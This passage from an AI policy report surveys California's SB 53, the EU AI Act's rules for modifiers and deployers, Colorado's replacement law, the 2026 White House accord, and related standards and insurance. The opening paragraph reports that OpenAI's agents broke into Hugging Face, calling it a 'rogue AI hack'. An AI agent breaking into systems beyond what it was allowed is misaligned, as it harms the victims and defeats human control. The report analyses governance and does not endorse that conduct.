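SB 53 also misses some serious events at the companies it covers. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This is probably because the law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires deaths, injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

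In the EU, the AI Act places duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model there, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that signatories promise to update a model's documentation when the model changes, which should help the deployers who rely on it. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither choice exempts a company from the Act. Because signing is only a promise, a researcher would still have to compare each company's practices before and after signing.

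The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The original text had no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

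| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for introducing technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members review whether it is complying |

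The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the standards are internal, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced way to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of these steps. An auditor's contract in January would therefore be weak evidence of change. The evidence would be stronger if the company had never had an outside auditor and the new one could rerun the company's tests and read its decision records.

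Microsoft and Amazon had leaders at the White House lunch but didn't sign the accord, Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Mistral and the Chinese developers aren't signatories either, which limits the accord's effect on the practice gap. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed, but four of them already score above the median of 0.88, so they could all improve without raising it. If Anthropic improved, the gap would widen. Of the five, only xAI could raise the median by improving. If its score rose from 0.65 to Meta's 1.32, the median would also rise to 1.32.

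### Modifiers and the one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider with duties of their own. The European Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines in 2025. Orrick explains that a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

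A common estimate of that computing is:

Training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens processed

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model processes, and a token counts each time it is processed. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A small firm then fine-tunes the model on 8,000 medical consultations of 500 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 12 million tokens.

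| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 12 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The firm has used less than a millionth of the original compute. To reach the threshold it would need about 417,000 times as much data, or 3.3 billion consultations. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so a modifier reaches the threshold only if it trains on a third as much text as the original developer did. Hardly anyone does, because fine-tuning is meant to reuse what the model has already learned. Methods such as LoRA need even less compute.

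The threshold is a reasonable test of whether someone has effectively made a new model, but a poor test of whether they have damaged the safeguards. Seth and colleagues also used 8,000 consultations, and their model's refusal rate fell by nearly 30 percentage points. The Commission can consider other signs of a significant change, but a small firm that checked only how much computing it used would conclude that it didn't need to do anything.

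A modifier above the threshold has to meet a provider's duties for its modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties. Below the threshold, Orrick reads the guidelines as leaving the original provider responsible, except perhaps when the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed, so the documentation may become outdated.

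Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require modifiers to report changes and accept audits. This could work for a company that fine-tunes through a developer's own service. It is harder with open weights, because a model could lose its open-source exemptions under the Act if its licence restricts modification too much, though the Commission allows narrow terms against uses that pose a significant risk to safety or rights.

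*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes combining the compute threshold with a check on whether the modification created or increased a risk. It also proposes testing the original and modified models together, a database of modifications, and simpler compliance for small firms. The risk check could catch the medical model, but everyone who fine-tunes a model would have to do at least some checking.

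Enforcement would be difficult under either test. In *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down*, Bertuzzi (2024) doubted that the EU's AI Office could monitor so many modifiers and suggested it might examine samples instead. A random sample would also show how much safety the typical modified model has lost. Nobody seems to have measured whether the guideline has changed modifiers' behaviour, and it has given most of them no reason to change.

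Product liability may affect more modifiers. Hacker and Holweg argue that someone who substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may have to pay for harm caused by defects. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They would define "substantial modification" the same way in both laws, so a good definition matters for each.

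### Deployers

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are the EU's main attempt to change what deployers do. They cover uses such as hiring, credit and education. A deployer will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. Most customer-service chatbots, including one like the airline's, fall outside these rules.

The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of these uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that it already regulates for safety. There is therefore no evidence yet that they work, but the delay gives researchers time to measure practice beforehand. If the share of high-risk deployers with records of human checks rose from 25% to 45% once the duties applied, while the share among similar deployers outside the rules rose from 25% to 35%, the law's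 effect would be about ten percentage points, not 20. Some deployers will prepare early, so the first survey should take place well before the deadline.

Colorado repealed its broad law for deployers before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it is due to start on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says the new law drops the general duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. Companies still have to tell people about the tools and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law also provides for human review and reconsideration of decisions, according to the law firm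 Proskauer.

A rejected job applicant may therefore get a person to review the decision, but the employer no longer has to assess the tool's risks each year. The new law could raise the share of deployers with human review but do little to increase impact assessments, which only 28% of large companies publicly report.

Much also depends on the meaning of "materially influence", which Colorado's attorney general must define in rules by 1 January, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. If the definition is narrow, employers could escape the law by giving a tool's score a little less weight, as they can in New York City.

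Even then, Colorado may not be able to enforce the law straight away. xAI sued over the original law, and the federal government joined the case. According to LawFuel, a court has paused enforcement of both the original law and its replacement. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court decides xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI can file up to 28 days after the state finishes its rules. If the rules come out on 1 January and xAI uses all 28 days, enforcement can't begin before 12 February.

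Other states have mostly passed narrower laws on chatbots and automated decisions, as Duball notes. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws, but the proposal wasn't law when AGORA collected it in July (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026), so a deployer operating in several states can't be sure which rules will remain in force. In the McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI publishes, conducted before Colorado changed its law, 41% of organisations named regulatory uncertainty as an obstacle to responsible AI.

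### Which rules firms say influence them

The same survey asked organisations which rules influenced their decisions about responsible AI. They could choose more than one:

| Rule or standard | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | Not asked | 36% |
| AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a US standards agency | Not asked | 33% |
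| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
| None of these, or no change | 17% | 12% |

The most influential rule is the GDPR, a data protection law rather than an AI law. It has applied since 2018 and carries large fines, so companies already have staff who deal with it. This suggests that a government could reach many deployers faster by explaining how existing law applies to AI than by waiting for new legislation.

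Some of the fall in "none" from 17% to 12% may come from a longer list of answers rather than from rules reaching more firms. The survey added two popular answers in 2025. A firm that followed only the NIST framework would have had to choose "none" or "other" the year before.

The answers are also a loose measure of influence. The share that named a US executive order rose slightly in 2025, although President Trump had revoked the Biden-era order early that year. Some respondents may have meant one of Trump's own orders, and others may have kept practices they adopted under the old one. A firm can also name a rule without following it. Still, 43% named the AI Act when most of its duties for deployers didn't yet apply, which suggests that some firms prepare for a law before they have to. Postponing the law could reduce that early work.

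### Default settings, usage policies and free tools

Changing a default can alter thousands of deployments without requiring their owners to learn anything. In an example from cybersecurity, Google reported in 2022 that it had turned on two-step verification for more than 150 million people, and that break-ins to their accounts had fallen by half. Users didn't have to volunteer, so the result is less likely to reflect unusually careful people. But Google chose accounts that were ready for the change, and the effect on others could be different.

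An AI supplier could similarly require human approval for refunds unless the customer turned it off, much as HubSpot does for most of its agents' actions. But a default doesn't help once people change it, as the owners of the exposed Ollama computers presumably did. To measure the effect, a supplier could turn the safeguard on for a random half of its new customers, then compare how many in each half had it on after three months and how many bad refunds each half made.

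Developers' usage policies apply to customers in every country where the developer sells, which no state law does. These policies change practice only if someone enforces them. Some custom GPTs, for example, collected passwords even though OpenAI banned it. OpenAI can remove such a product or cut off a customer, but the publisher of an open-weight model can do little about a copy on a private machine. Chae and colleagues found that most popular open-weight models don't come with an acceptable-use policy.

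The number of accounts a developer bans doesn't show how well its policy works, because bans may rise when more customers break the rules or when the developer catches more of those who do. Testing a random sample of customers' products every six months would distinguish these two causes.

Free safety tools, such as Mistral's Shieldstral filter, mainly help people who run open-weight models. But organisations most often lack knowledge and training, and a clinic that installs a free filter still has to work out which answers to block and what to do when the filter stops a legitimate question about drug doses. Testing the clinic's live system, unlike counting downloads, would show whether it has solved those problems.

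### Standards, buyers, insurers and courts

ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and reviewing its own work. An outside body can certify that the organisation does so. The certificate is evidence about the management system, so a certified airline could still have a chatbot that misstates the refund policy. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance with no certificate, so a firm that says it uses the framework may have reorganised its whole AI programme or changed very little.

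Buyers can give suppliers a reason to follow voluntary standards. A hospital group could refuse to buy a diagnostic tool unless the supplier shows test results on patients like its own. Small buyers have less influence, though, and most of the Australian organisations in Fifth Quadrant's survey hadn't checked their suppliers' claims. A government that put the same few questions in all its contracts could help small firms too, because suppliers could reuse the answers.

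Insurers could charge careful deployers less, or refuse to cover an agent that makes payments without human approval. To set the right price, they need to know how often each kind of deployment fails, and they can't get those rates from the incident databases. Insurance can make a deployer less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes.

Courts already hold deployers liable without a special AI law, as the airline found. Duball describes litigation as a growing business risk for deployers. Among frontier developers, OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But a customer who loses $812 will rarely sue, since a lawyer may cost more than that, and someone who never learns that AI made the decision can't sue over it. Liability therefore works best for large, visible harms and does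 little to reduce the small everyday errors that make up much of typical practice.

### A comparison with cybersecurity

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to raise the baseline for cybersecurity. The scheme certifies organisations for five basic kinds of protection, and the government requires the certificate for some of its contracts.

The government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Some of that difference probably comes from the kind of organisation that applies. Suppose other firms make 50 claims per 1,000 policies a year and certified firms make four, which is 92% fewer. The effect of certification depends on how many claims the certified firms would have made without it:

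| Claims the certified firms would have made anyway, per 1,000 | Claims they made | Reduction due to certification |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 92% |
| 20 | 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% |

Some smaller organisations also get free insurance with their certificate. Owners who forget they have it may not claim after an attack, which would make certification look better than it is. But some uncertified firms have all five protections, which lowers the claims in the comparison group and makes the protections look less useful. Comparing each firm's claims before and after certification would help, though firms often apply just after a scare, when their claims would probably have fallen anyway. A fairer test would offer free help with certification to a random half of the firms that wanted it.

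The evidence that the protections themselves work is stronger. Researchers at Lancaster University tested them against 200 known vulnerabilities on networks modelled on those of small companies, and the protections fully or partly blocked nearly all the attacks. So the 92% is unlikely to be entirely a selection effect.

The bigger problem is that only 5% of British businesses reported following Cyber Essentials more than a decade after its launch. Even if certification prevents 80% of those firms' claims, and they would otherwise have faced the same risk as other firms, it would reduce total claims by only about 4% (0.05 × 80%). A default that reached half of all firms and prevented 20% of their claims would reduce the total by 10%.

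The comparison with Cyber Essentials works better for AI security than for wrong answers. Limiting an agent's access to email and keeping its software up to date are much like the scheme's protections, and an assessor could check them in the same way at a bakery or a bank. But each deployer has to check an AI system's answers against its own policies or records. The supplier may also replace the model during the year, so a yearly certificate could describe a system that the deployer no longer uses. A basic AI certificate could cover access limits, human approval of payments and a way to switch the system off, but the deployer would have to repeat its own tests whenever the model or the policy changed.
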